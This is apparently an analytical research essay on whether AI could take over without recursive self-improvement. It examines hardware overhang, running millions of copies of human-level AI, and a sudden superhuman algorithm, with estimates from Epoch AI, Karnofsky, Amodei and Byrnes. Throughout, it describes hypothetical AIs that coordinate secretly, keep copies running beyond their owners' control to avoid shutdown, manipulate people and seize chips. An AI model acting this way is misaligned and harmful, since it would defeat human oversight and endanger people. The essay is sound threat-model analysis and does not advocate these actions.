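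Developers have also been increasing the size of their training runs faster than the chip stock has grown. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. We should expect this in a hardware-limited world, where the most capable system is also close to the largest its developer can afford.

A developer could still divert a good deal of computing power from other uses. The forum post *Taboo "compute overhang"* argues that people use the term in several incompatible ways, and suggests defining an overhang by how far developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. Epoch AI's figures allow a rough estimate of the overhang under that definition.

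Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that it used about half its computing power that year for research and half for serving customers. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments and a minority to final training runs. If the same was true in 2025, final training runs took less than a quarter of the total, and OpenAI could have made them at least four times as large by using all its computing power for them. If it had also obtained every running AI chip in the world, it would have had about nine times as much computing power, enough to make the runs at least 36 times as large.

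At fivefold growth a year, training runs grow fourfold in a little over ten months and 36-fold in about two years and three months. A developer that stopped everything else could therefore skip roughly a year of growth. To skip much more, it would have to take over its competitors' chips, which it could not do quietly or quickly by ordinary means. Such a jump could still matter if AI were already close to being able to take over, but it is far smaller than the thousandfold surplus in the table above.

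These numbers mostly support Grace's view that AI has already used up its hardware overhang, at least for the algorithms that people know about.

### How a better algorithm could bring the overhang back

Whether a chip is spare depends on the software. If every chip in the world is busy and someone finds a way to run the same AI with a hundredth of the computing power, 99% of those chips become available for more copies. The 2026 chip shortage is therefore weak evidence against a large overhang later.

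Chess shows how large a hidden overhang can be. In 1997, IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke found that the modern chess program Stockfish can play at Deep Blue's level on an ordinary PC from 1994, though nobody had such a program at the time. Better algorithms had the same effect as about a hundredfold increase in computing power, or ten years of hardware progress.

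But Stockfish's developers built up their advantage over many years, and gradual gains do not produce a sudden surplus. hippke also found that chess programs based on neural networks adapt less well to slow machines, so some new methods may work only on new hardware.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year for frontier language models. Epoch AI puts the yearly factor between 9 and 900, depending on the score.

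Better algorithms explain only part of this fall. AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, and adjusting for that turns a 5- to 10-fold fall in price into something like a 4- to 8-fold one. Competition may also have cut profit margins, and a small model can match a larger one on a benchmark but be worse at other tasks.

Raw counts of computing power can also understate growth in the capacity to run AI agents. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year when computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Running agents depends on memory and the links between chips as well as the number of operations.

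If software efficiency alone improved fourfold a year, a developer with enough chips to run 1,000 copies of a new AI could run 4,000 on the same chips a year later. This large increase would take a year and further research, and other developers would be making similar gains. But it would not require recursive self-improvement. Prices were already falling like this when people did nearly all AI research, so freezing AI's contribution would probably slow the trend without ending it.

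A single large advance would be more dangerous, and nobody knows how likely one is. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, for example, guesses that one gaming GPU could run a human-level AI of a kind nobody has yet invented.

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect large efficiency gains. In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website for their book, they point out that a data centre uses as much electricity as a small city and a person about as much as a large light bulb. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because a data centre runs many copies of a model at once. Epoch AI lists one Anthropic-Amazon site at 1.1 gigawatts and about 700,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 1,600 watts each. If one H100-equivalent could run one human-level AI, that AI would use about 16 times as much power as a person, which leaves plenty of room for improvement but far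 less than the comparison suggests.

It also matters whether humans or AI would make the advance. A commenter on *Taboo "compute overhang"* distinguishes an overhang before anyone builds human-level AI from one afterwards. The first exists if an algorithm could reach human-level AI before developers have scaled up their training runs as far as they can. The second is the extra ability the same chips could provide once AI had helped improve the algorithms. Only the first is clearly an alternative to recursive self-improvement. Using the second would take more AI research, which would amount to recursive self-improvement if AI did most of it and got better at research as a result.

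### Whether a pause would create an overhang

Some people have argued that the overhang is a reason not to slow AI down. If developers stopped training larger models while chipmakers kept selling chips, the first developer to resume could train a model far larger than any before it. If developers instead always used as much computing power as they could afford, each model would be only somewhat better than the last, and people would have time to adapt. Yudkowsky and Soares write that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made this argument for moving fast in 2023.

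If developers paused for two years and then returned to the size of training run they would have reached anyway, the next model would use 25 times as much computing power as the last one, assuming fivefold growth a year. The real jump would probably be smaller, because the world's chip stock would grow only about ninefold in that time even if it kept tripling every year. Companies with no new models to sell would also have less money and less reason to buy chips.

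The model after the pause would be no larger than the one developers would otherwise have trained by that date. The pause would remove the models in between, which might have given people some warning, but it would also give everyone two more years to prepare. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much people learn from intermediate models and how much they could achieve without them. An overhang is a stronger argument against stopping only the training and then lifting every limit at once than against pausing in general. Governments could also restrict chip production during a pause, or let training runs grow in stages afterwards.

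Sandberg considered a similar idea in 2010, wondering whether society might deliberately slow Moore's law to prevent a late and sudden breakthrough. He doubted that anyone would want to.

Racing has the opposite problem, because it uses up spare chips only if it doesn't also lead people to build more. Yudkowsky and Soares note that Altman himself later built far more hardware. OpenAI's data centres drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, according to Epoch AI.

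Their main reply is that an AI could use a large share of the world's computing power and still be clever enough to invent algorithms that need much less. A thousand faster, smarter AIs might soon follow. This is a fair objection to racing, but it relies on AI doing AI research, so it doesn't help to show that an overhang would be enough by itself.

They also point out that chips become available when training ends, whether or not the AI can improve itself. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the same chips can then run a very large number of copies. Shulman and Sandberg's hardware-limited case assumes that running one copy takes nearly all the computing power its makers can afford. With present methods, training takes that much and running one copy takes far less, so an overhang can appear as soon as training finishes, even during a chip shortage.

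### What more chips can do

In the overhang argument, running more copies of an AI, running it faster and making it larger count as interchangeable. Running more copies is the easy one, because it only requires loading the same files onto other machines.

Speed is harder to increase with spare computing power. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each one the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory. Epoch AI modelled this for Kimi K2.6, a large open model, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. In theory, reading the parameters takes about 0.9 milliseconds per token. At the efficiency Epoch AI found in real tests, it would take about 3 milliseconds, and other delays add about 5 more.

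That is roughly 125 tokens a second for a single user, or perhaps three times as many if a small model drafts tokens ahead and the large one checks them. Epoch AI assumes that ordinary users want at least 35 tokens a second. Spare racks could therefore run each copy at perhaps 4 to 11 times that minimum speed, but adding still more racks would not shorten the fixed delay. Smaller models or different chips could go faster.

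A larger model takes longest because training it usually takes months. In the meantime, developers can let the existing model think for longer or make many attempts at each problem. The claim that an AI could expand "within days" is therefore right about the number of copies, partly right about their speed and mostly wrong about the size of the model.

With enough attempts, an AI can reliably succeed at a task it usually fails. If it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking into a computer system per attempt, a thousand independent attempts give it a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. This works when a failed attempt has minor consequences and the AI can tell which attempt succeeded. It works much less well for persuading a general or planning a war, where the AI may get only one chance. Running more copies of the AI also doesn't help if they all make the same mistake for the same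 reason.

Adding more workers doesn't always save time. Sandberg doubted that 10,000 researchers could achieve in one year what 1,000 could in ten, because some work has to wait for earlier results. An AI running a vast number of copies would still have to wait for a cell culture to grow, for example.

Spare computing power would therefore help most by making a takeover too fast for people to respond to. An AI that was almost able to take over could become able to within days, with no new research and little warning. But running on even a million chips probably wouldn't give an AI a necessary ability that it lacked.

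An overhang also does not guarantee a lead over rivals. If several companies own large numbers of chips, they can all use a new algorithm as soon as they learn of it. A small team might find the algorithm first and still have to rent most of its computing power from larger competitors. Its advantage would last only as long as the algorithm stayed secret, unless the team could win before anyone else caught up.

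### Measuring the overhang

The size of an overhang is the computing power that one developer, or an AI acting alone, could redirect within a few weeks, divided by the least computing power that could train or run an AI of a given ability. Epoch AI's figures give a rough idea of the first quantity, and companies could make it more precise by reporting how they split their chips between training, experiments and customers. The second quantity depends partly on algorithms that nobody has found.

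Researchers could get some evidence about the bottom number by repeating hippke's chess experiment with language models. They could train a model with the best methods of 2026 but only the computing power of a 2020 model, then test how capable it is. Doing this for each year in between would show whether efficiency improves steadily or in jumps. They would need to count chip-hours instead of prices and test a broad range of abilities instead of a single benchmark.

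If efficiency improved about fourfold every year, developers could use each gain as it arrived, and no large surplus would build up. But if most of the improvement came from a few discoveries worth 30- or 100-fold each, another such discovery could suddenly make most of the world's chips spare. Epoch AI's range of 9 to 900 is too wide to tell these cases apart. Even a good historical record could not rule out a jump larger than any in the past.

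## The view that many copies of a human-level AI would be enough

In the overhang argument, spare chips are used to run many copies of an AI that is already close to being able to win. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made a stronger claim in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes. He argued that AIs no smarter than people could defeat humanity by outnumbering people and gathering more resources.

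Karnofsky's AI has no body but can do anything a person could do working remotely from a computer. He uses "defeat" to mean that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He accepts the argument that a superintelligence could win through better technology and manipulation, but he thinks the danger doesn't depend on superintelligence. If a huge and fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet were trying to bring down civilization over the internet, we would worry even if none of them was a genius.

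He sets aside why AIs would attack and assumes they would coordinate with each other. This assumption matters more here than in Bostrom's story, where a single system does everything.

### Where the hundreds of millions come from

Karnofsky's calculation starts from the chips that become free when training ends. According to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* (2025), developers commonly train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips, while each running instance needs only a few dozen. The number of copies those chips can run is:

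copies = training compute / (compute per second per copy × seconds each copy runs)

Karnofsky took his inputs from a report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimates how much computing power advanced AI needs, partly by comparison with the brain. He assumed 10^30 operations for training and 10^14 operations per second to run each copy. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the amount of computation used for training could run about 317 million copies for a year. He notes that this is more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, and over 100 times the US armed forces including reserves. It is also about 6% of the world's 5 billion people of working age.

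Karnofsky's arithmetic is right, but his footnotes show how much the result depends on the inputs. He assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the computation in Cotra's central estimate, and that the training run is ten times as large as her report expects anyone to be able to afford in 2036, the year he imagines. With her central figures for both, the result is 3.2 million copies. Karnofsky says, correctly, that her central assumptions would strengthen his point, because they put human-level AI later and require a much larger training run. *Counting AGIs* (2024), a survey of such estimates, cites one by Tom Davidson that assumes 10^36 operations for training and 10^16 per second to run each copy, which gives about 3 trillion copies.

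The number of copies that can run at once also depends on how long training took. If the developer did all 10^30 operations in 100 days, a common length for a training run, its chips could run about 1.2 billion copies at once. Copies can also work all 168 hours of the week, while a typical full-time employee works about 40, so 317 million copies could work as many hours as 1.3 billion people.

Christiano estimates that a billion-dollar team would need a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the world. A billion dollars pays for about 5,000 people at $200,000 each, so the threshold would be about 50 million skilled workers. Karnofsky's population is 26 times that size, so by this rough measure it would be enough.

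### When each copy is expensive

Karnofsky wrote before there were *reasoning models*, which produce long intermediate text before they answer. These models get better results when they write more, so developers can get a more capable AI by using more computing power each time they run it, instead of using more to train it.

*Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* (2025) applies this to Karnofsky's scenario. OpenAI's o3 model, at its most expensive setting, cost about $3,000 per puzzle on a visual reasoning test on which ordinary online workers score 75%. The post estimates that frontier models will cost about 1,000 times more to deploy than people had expected, and concludes that this makes a takeover by a swarm of human-level AIs much less plausible.

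Toby Ord makes the argument more generally in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). If a new model needs 100 times as much computing power for each task, its developer can use it on only 1% as many tasks. The first human-level AI might cost more than the wages of the people it could replace. Its owner then couldn't use profits from the first copies to pay for more. Researchers and governments might then have some time to study the AI before it changed much.

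Karnofsky's sum is easy to redo with higher running costs:

| Case | Operations for training | Operations per second per copy | Copies for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's figures | 10^30 | 10^14 | 317 million |
| Copies cost 100 times as much | 10^30 | 10^16 | 3.2 million |
| Copies cost 1,000 times as much | 10^30 | 10^17 | 317,000 |
| Largest known training run, cheap copies | 5 × 10^26 | 10^13 | 1.6 million |

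The last row uses Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch knew of in mid-2026. The compute needed to run each copy is Davidson's estimate for GPT-4, which assumes about 10^12 operations per token and that ten tokens a second match one person's reading, thinking and writing. If the copies needed 100 times as many tokens for their reasoning, there would be only 16,000 of them.

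If each AI copy cost 1,000 times as much to run, Karnofsky's developer would still have more workers than Google. But even working around the clock, those copies would work only as many hours as 1.3 million people, far fewer than the 50 million in Christiano's estimate.

Ord's own rules of thumb suggest that the number of copies would fall even further than to his 1%. Suppose a developer reaches human level by using 100 times the computing power per task instead of a bigger training run. By Ord's rule, this improves performance about as much as making the training run 25 times larger. The developer can therefore use a training run 25 times smaller, and reaches human level about two years earlier if training runs grow fivefold a year. But it also has about 25 times fewer chips to run copies on. The model is about five times smaller, so each copy needs 20 times as much computing power rather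 than 100. Altogether, the developer can run 500 times fewer copies, or about 630,000 instead of 317 million.

These copies might not stay expensive for long. In a comment on the *Implications* post, the pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that developers don't have to sell the expensive version. They can have it solve many problems, remove the dead ends from its reasoning, and train a cheaper model to reach answers more directly.

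Ord discusses the same possibility, using DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero as an example. Its final network played at about the level of a human professional without any search. When the program ran a long search before every move, it reached a rating of 5,185, far above any human.

This method works best where a computer can check the answers, as in Go, mathematics and programming. Other commenters asked what would check them for a task such as summarising a book. The method could still make copies much cheaper to run for many tasks that matter in a takeover, such as hacking. If a developer kept the expensive version private until it had a cheap one, outsiders would never get the period of study that Ord hopes for.

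### What copies cost now

*Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) compares the cost of AI agents with that of human software engineers, who cost about $120 an hour. It uses a METR chart that shows the length of task each model could complete at a given cost, with length measured by the time a person would need. The models cost between $0.40 and $40 per hour of human work at their most economical, but far more near the limit of their ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 an hour. Ord takes this as moderate evidence that hourly costs rise as models take on longer tasks.

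He cautions that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimated from an older, expensive model. His method may also overstate costs near a model's limit. It divides the maximum spending allowed per task by the length of task the model completes half the time, so a few very long tasks can push up the apparent hourly rate. In METR's data on individual tasks, those that frontier models completed near their limit typically cost about 3% of what a person would have charged, and this share has not risen as models have improved.

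Even if the first human-level AI did cost $350 an hour, that cost might soon fall. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* (2026) reports that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. That is faster than the 5- to 10-fold a year that Gundlach and colleagues found. At Epoch AI's rate, $350 an hour would fall to $27 after a year and about $2 after two.

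Existing chips can already run many copies of an AI. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million, counting only tasks that AI could already do. A year later, Epoch AI estimated that the memory chips shipped from 2025 through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million agents at once, using frontier models. Li and Bye write that agents on this scale could easily work more hours than all US knowledge workers combined. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts the upper bound with cheap models at nearly 2 billion agents.

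These figures are for all companies combined. A developer with a tenth of the world's chips could run about 3 million to 17 million frontier agents. They would work as many hours as roughly 14 million to 72 million people, which is around Christiano's threshold.

But the agents are not yet human-level in Karnofsky's sense. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own office. None met the standard it expects of an employee, according to its *Our latest work*. Enough computing power to run a very large AI workforce may therefore exist before human-level AI does.

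### A country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a similar population in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He expects that the chips used to train a "powerful AI" could run millions of instances of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies could do unrelated jobs or collaborate, perhaps with some groups trained for particular tasks. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks readers to imagine 50 million people appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. He thinks such a country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to try.

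The speeds are plausible. O'Reilly's *This Week in AI* (2026) reports that the fastest mode of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produces about 750 tokens a second, 14 times its normal speed, which is therefore about 54 tokens a second. People type a little over one token a second, and Davidson generously allows about 13 for everything a person reads, thinks and writes. By these measures, the model runs at 4 to 46 times human speed normally and 56 to 650 times in the fast mode. If it needs ten tokens where a person needs one, these multiples fall tenfold.

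Amodei's millions of fast instances amount to tens or hundreds of millions of workers, which is close to Karnofsky's total. But Amodei's scenario supports Karnofsky's claim less than it would if the AIs were only human-level. Each of them is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, so if they won, it might be because of their ability and not their numbers.

Amodei also expects AI to help create this population. He says AI already writes much of Anthropic's code and may build its successors by itself in one or two years. The dependence on AI's help is even clearer in the scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Compute Forecast* (2025) projects that a leading company will run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed on 6% of its computing power. That is again equivalent to 50 million workers, but the company can run them only after AI research has made its algorithms much more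 efficient.

### Taking away the research loop

Karnofsky's argument also includes a feedback loop. He expects the first copies to increase their number in two ways. They can earn money to buy or rent more hardware, which could quickly bring the population to billions. They can also research how to use computing power more efficiently, which allows more copies to run and do more research. He says this could lead to explosive growth.

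The second route is recursive self-improvement because the AI as a whole gets better at AI research, even though no single copy gets smarter. To see whether Karnofsky's argument depends on this route, we can suppose that the copies do every kind of work except AI research.

The initial population is unaffected, since it depends only on the chips that trained the model. The population could also still grow through its earnings, but the supply of chips limits that growth. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about a ninth of the world's running AI chips. A developer with the same share and 317 million copies could reach nearly 3 billion by renting every other chip. But its competitors would want those chips for their own AIs, and *Counting AGIs* suggests that governments might also restrict access to them. More realistically, a developer might double or triple its population and then have to wait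 for new chips. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

Without the self-improvement loop, Karnofsky's scenario still has several hundred million skilled AI workers at the start and perhaps a billion a year later. If his inputs are right, that workforce is so large that his argument doesn't need self-improvement.

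If copies start out 1,000 times as expensive, the initial population is only 317,000, and the outcome depends on how fast it grows. Suppose chips increase 3.3-fold a year and human-led research makes software four times as efficient each year, which is roughly what past price falls imply. The population then grows about 13-fold a year, reaching 4 million after one year, 55 million after two and over 700 million after three.

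On these assumptions, high running costs delay Karnofsky's population of AIs by less than three years, but make its arrival much more gradual. People would live with thousands and then millions of human-level AIs before there were enough to overpower anyone, and could change their laws and defences in the meantime. Ord's argument therefore weakens the claim that mass copying would bring a sudden takeover more than it weakens the claim that mass copying could bring one at all.

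*Counting AGIs* gives several reasons why AI might stay near human level for some years after reaching it. Progress might plateau, governments might impose a pause, or a war over Taiwan might cut off the supply of chips. Companies might hold back for safety reasons, or each new training run might take a long time. In any of these cases, the number of copies would largely determine how much AI changed the world. A pause on new models would not reduce that number unless it also limited how many copies of existing models people ran.

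Karnofsky thinks that keeping human-level AI to a small share of the world's chips could be dangerous in a different way, because the unused chips would form a hardware overhang that a single escaped AI could exploit with little competition.

Hundreds of millions of skilled AIs would probably do some AI research. *Counting AGIs* estimates that between thousands and tens of thousands of people are behind recent AI progress, so even the 317,000 expensive copies would outnumber them. If there were enough human-level AIs to win by force of numbers, recursive self-improvement could easily begin too, and Karnofsky's argument shows at most that the AIs wouldn't need it to take over.

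### What numbers cannot do

Some work is hard to divide. If a fraction *s* of a project has to happen in sequence and *n* workers share the rest perfectly, they finish it 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*) times as fast as one worker. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. When 5% of the work is sequential, a thousand workers are 19.6 times as fast as one, and a million are just under 20 times as fast.

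Amodei's speed figures matter partly because faster copies can finish sequential thinking sooner. Amodei accepts that the copies would still have to wait for physical processes.

How much this weakens Karnofsky's argument depends on what a takeover requires. Developing a new weapon may take a long series of experiments, each depending on the last. But copies can search thousands of computer systems for flaws, trade in many markets or talk to a million people at the same time. People must also do sequential work one step at a time, so AIs delayed by it are not necessarily slower than their opponents, though they could still lose the advantage of surprise.

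Copies of one model also tend to share its blind spots. Suppose that *n* copies each estimate whether a plan will work, and that the correlation between their errors is *ρ*. Averaging their estimates is then only as good as averaging *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, averaging a million copies' estimates is about as good as averaging ten independent ones. Shared errors matter little when the work is mostly labour, such as writing code that either runs or doesn't, but they matter a great deal when judging how a government will react to a threat. An opponent who found a way to fool one copy could probably fool most of the others.

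Amodei's specially trained subgroups might have fewer mistakes in common, and Karnofsky's AIs could come from several companies and have different weaknesses. But the more the AIs differ, the less reason there is to expect them to have the same goals.

Another objection is that AIs without bodies depend on power stations and factories that people run. Karnofsky replies that they could recruit or pay human helpers and operate machines remotely. Amodei adds that people already do much on behalf of others they have never met. These are good answers to the claim that AIs can't act in the physical world, but it is less clear that AIs could keep the world's chip factories and electricity grids running during a war with the people who operate them.

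People could also switch the copies off. Karnofsky agrees that this makes a takeover harder, but he expects a large population of AIs to find a way to keep enough copies running beyond their owners' control.

Coordination seems to me the weakest part of the argument.

Karnofsky mostly assumes that the copies would work together, noting that they could coordinate through something as simple as email. But identical copies don't necessarily have a common aim. If each copy's main goal is to finish its own task, two copies with competing tasks are rivals. Amodei doubts that models pursue a single coherent goal. He says they pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations in training and behave differently in different circumstances.

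A conspiracy among millions of copies would also be hard to keep secret. If each of 317 million copies had a one-in-ten-million chance per year of leaking the plan, it would leak about 30 times a year. The AIs could reduce this risk by telling only a few copies until the last moment, as rebels often do before a civil war. People might also ignore the leaks. Karnofsky expects scattered incidents of AIs causing trouble but doesn't think they would make the world stop using AI.

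Whether the attackers need a lead also depends on coordination between AIs. Critics object that if many companies and governments have AI, they will keep each other in check. Karnofsky replies that this doesn't help if the AIs all side with each other against people, because the outcome then depends on the total strength of AIs compared with humans. No developer would then have to be ahead of the others. But if three developers have equally large AI populations and only one population rebels, the rebels have a third of the world's AI labour, and the other two thirds may be working for their opponents.

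## The view that an AI could be superhuman as soon as it is trained

An AI that was already far more capable than people when its training ended would not need to outnumber them. It would not need to improve itself either, because ordinary training would have done the work that Bostrom assigns to the self-improvement stage. (The scenario in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also turns on a newly trained model.)

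Byrnes (2025) makes the most detailed recent case for this view in *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects a small group to build a superintelligence with little computing power and essentially no warning, and he doesn't think this requires recursive self-improvement.

### An algorithm that nobody has found

Byrnes thinks language models are the wrong kind of algorithm. He thinks they get nearly all their ability from imitating human text, which quickly takes them to the limits of what people already know and then stops helping. Companies push a little further by adding computing power and doing a lot of research and development. He expects someone to find a different algorithm, with a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", that can work out new skills for itself.

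Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. Its design has to fit into a fairly small genome, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with that one design invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which has much to do with life on the African savannah. Byrnes regards the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as more or less a single learning algorithm repeated across 100 million similar units. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of what those units do. He argues that if one of these theories were correct and complete, somebody could turn it into a program that reasons and invents as people do.

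Byrnes illustrates the difference with industrial design. An economist might expect people to do a lot of work adapting AI to that job. Someone who expects language models to become fully general might think AI will do the adapting. Byrnes thinks no adapting will be needed, because a person who wants to become an industrial designer learns how, using the same kind of brain as everyone else.

He also guesses that the new algorithm will be so efficient that one gaming GPU could train a human-level AI from scratch, using less than a thousandth of the computing power that went into GPT-4. That would be about 2 × 10^22 operations, or 1/25,000 of the number used to train Grok 4. Ten H100s, at about 10^15 operations a second each, could do it in 23 days at full speed, which roughly fits his guess that training would take a couple of weeks. Tens of thousands of people or groups could afford it.

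Byrnes based these figures on his own opinions about which computations the brain performs. He said the new algorithm would probably arrive in 5 to 25 years, but that nobody really knows.

### Thirty person-years or several million

Whether a takeover is sudden depends more on how much work remains once people notice the algorithm than on when the algorithm arrives. Byrnes guesses that going from "seemingly irrelevant" AI to superintelligence will take 0 to 30 person-years of research.

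Before that stretch begins, the new kind of AI would look like a niche interest. Byrnes compares it to probabilistic programming today, a branch of AI that has enthusiasts and a few commercial uses but that most people ignore. Language models have made it harder for a rival method to get attention, since it has to do something impressive that they can't. He expects most of the difficult research to happen before the new kind of AI can do that.

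He has two reasons for thinking that little work would remain afterwards. First, a system that has to discover things for itself would reach human level without relying on imitation, so whatever carries it that far should carry it further. A system that learns by imitation gains human knowledge more easily but then runs out of people to imitate. Second, developers could give the system more artificial neurons, run it faster, copy it, and merge what the copies learn.

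He expects the transition to take at most two years of calendar time. At the low end, an AI might cross both thresholds in a single training run, perhaps within the same week. The resulting AI would still have gaps in its knowledge. If asked about a subject missing from its training, it might have to spend a day reading, which at its speed would amount to months or years of study. It would then understand the subject better than any human expert.

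Byrnes thinks people would get little practice with weaker versions, because he doubts that developers would release any. Developers' costs would be so low that they would not urgently need revenue, and their engineers could be making the next version much better instead of preparing a product.

*AI 2027* also describes a takeoff that lasts months, but for a different reason. In terms of Bostrom's formula, it assumes that recalcitrance is high and rising, and that optimization power rises even faster. Byrnes assumes that recalcitrance will be low, so a modest and constant effort is enough. He says that closing the same gap in ability takes millions of person-years of research in *AI 2027*. A company with 3,000 researchers would need more than 300 years to do even one million person-years of research, so AI has to do almost all of it.

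Thirty people could do 30 person-years of work in one year. If their AI became good enough halfway through to double their speed, the second half would take three months and the whole project nine. If the AI made them ten times as fast, the project would take about six and a half months. A self-improvement loop would therefore save Byrnes's team between three and six months, while removing the loop from *AI 2027* would add centuries.

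Byrnes disagrees with Yudkowsky on this point. He thinks the competence that would make an AI excellent at AI research would also make it excellent at everything else, so it would already be superhuman by the time recursive self-improvement could start. He accepts that it could then improve itself further, but questions whether that would matter by then.

The weak point in Byrnes's account is the first system's lead over rivals. If a superintelligence needs only ten chips and a recipe, anyone who learns the recipe can have one a few weeks later. He answers that the first system would find many unguarded chips and people it could manipulate, and that whatever it seized would help it seize more. His account therefore depends on a lead of a few weeks being enough for a takeover.

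### Who would discover it

One objection is that language models will discover the new algorithm, which would make Byrnes's route another form of AI doing AI research. Byrnes disagrees. In 2025 he expected language models to remain a helpful tool, like a search engine or a programming library. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic counts against that comparison, since search engines have not doubled the pace of a leading laboratory. But most of the work at Anthropic improves language models, and being good at that might not help much in finding a replacement for them.

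If an AI discovered the algorithm, the path to takeover would include AI research done by AI. That still might not be a self-improvement loop, because one discovery would be enough and the AI that made it need not get any better at research. Byrnes says he isn't sure he cares who makes the discovery, because he is concerned with what happens afterward.

Others object that someone would have found such a valuable algorithm by now. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare in technologies where people could make a lot of money, but he offers a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin. He also points out that nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis, despite a million-dollar prize, and that its proof might still be simple.

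AI helped to prove it in November 2026. The long wait fits his point that a valuable answer can stay hidden for generations. The proof is some evidence against his view that language models struggle outside familiar ground, but how strong depends on how far its ideas went beyond what mathematicians had already written down.

In July 2026 Byrnes added a reply to the argument that a new kind of AI might need a long series of algorithmic improvements, since language models became far more efficient through many years of them. Byrnes thinks this story is somewhat misleading. As far as it is true, he says, the gains come from features peculiar to language models, especially their dependence on huge amounts of data and computing power.

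He may be right, but this also excludes the best-documented case of an AI method developing from a curiosity into something powerful. His estimate of 30 person-years then rests mainly on the brain, which nobody has reverse-engineered, and on programs that play board games.

### AlphaGo Zero

Byrnes compares the future AI he describes to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself to play board games. Its immediate predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, is the usual example of an AI becoming superhuman in a single training run. DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero's results in *Nature* in October 2017.

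AlphaGo Zero started with the rules of Go and random moves, and learned only by playing against itself, whereas earlier versions of AlphaGo had learned partly from records of human games. After 36 hours of training, it was stronger than the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in 2016. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat that version by 100 games to none. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days, which won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier version.

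Yudkowsky commented that AlphaGo had quickly surpassed human ability without any recursive self-improvement. He wrote that reality had turned out more extreme than his own position in his debate with Hanson. AlphaGo Zero produced its own training games, but people had designed its learning algorithm and the program never worked on it. Its training improved its play without making it better at designing Go programs.

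AlphaGo Zero's training also looks more sudden than the progress of Go programs as a whole. These are the ratings that DeepMind reported, on the Elo scale:

| Version | First major match or publication | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | early 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | late 2017 | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero went from random play to superhuman play at Go in days, but the best Go program in the world improved over two years. Computers had already been beating top professionals for a year and a half when AlphaGo Zero appeared. An AI that goes from no ability to superhuman ability in a week of training is a shock only if no other AI is nearly as good when the training starts.

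Go is also unusually suited to this kind of learning. The program is given the exact rules, can play millions of games at almost no cost, and always receives the correct result. An AI learning to run a company or build a weapon has no perfect simulator, and its failures use up money and time. Hanson replied to Yudkowsky that computer science has produced many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists, without bringing human-level AI much closer.

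AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that human ability is not a natural stopping point, and that a program can pass it without human examples to copy. It provides very little evidence about whether a similarly simple method exists for everything people do.

### Would a weaker version come first?

In his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", Christiano made the standard argument against a sudden jump. Before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, he argued, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse, and it will already be changing the world. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff by his definition would be very noticeable.

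He also responded to the argument from chimpanzees. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so a small change in what it selected for could greatly increase that ability. AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful at every stage, so he expected them to make the easy improvements along the way.

Christiano's argument implies that developers would use the improvements on Byrnes's list early. They would give a system more neurons, speed and copies to make up for its flaws, rather than wait until it was as good as a human brain and then add everything at once. Byrnes replies that progress can be smooth only if some bottleneck slows it down. The bottleneck would have to let the AI look impressive but keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he cannot think of one that would do both.

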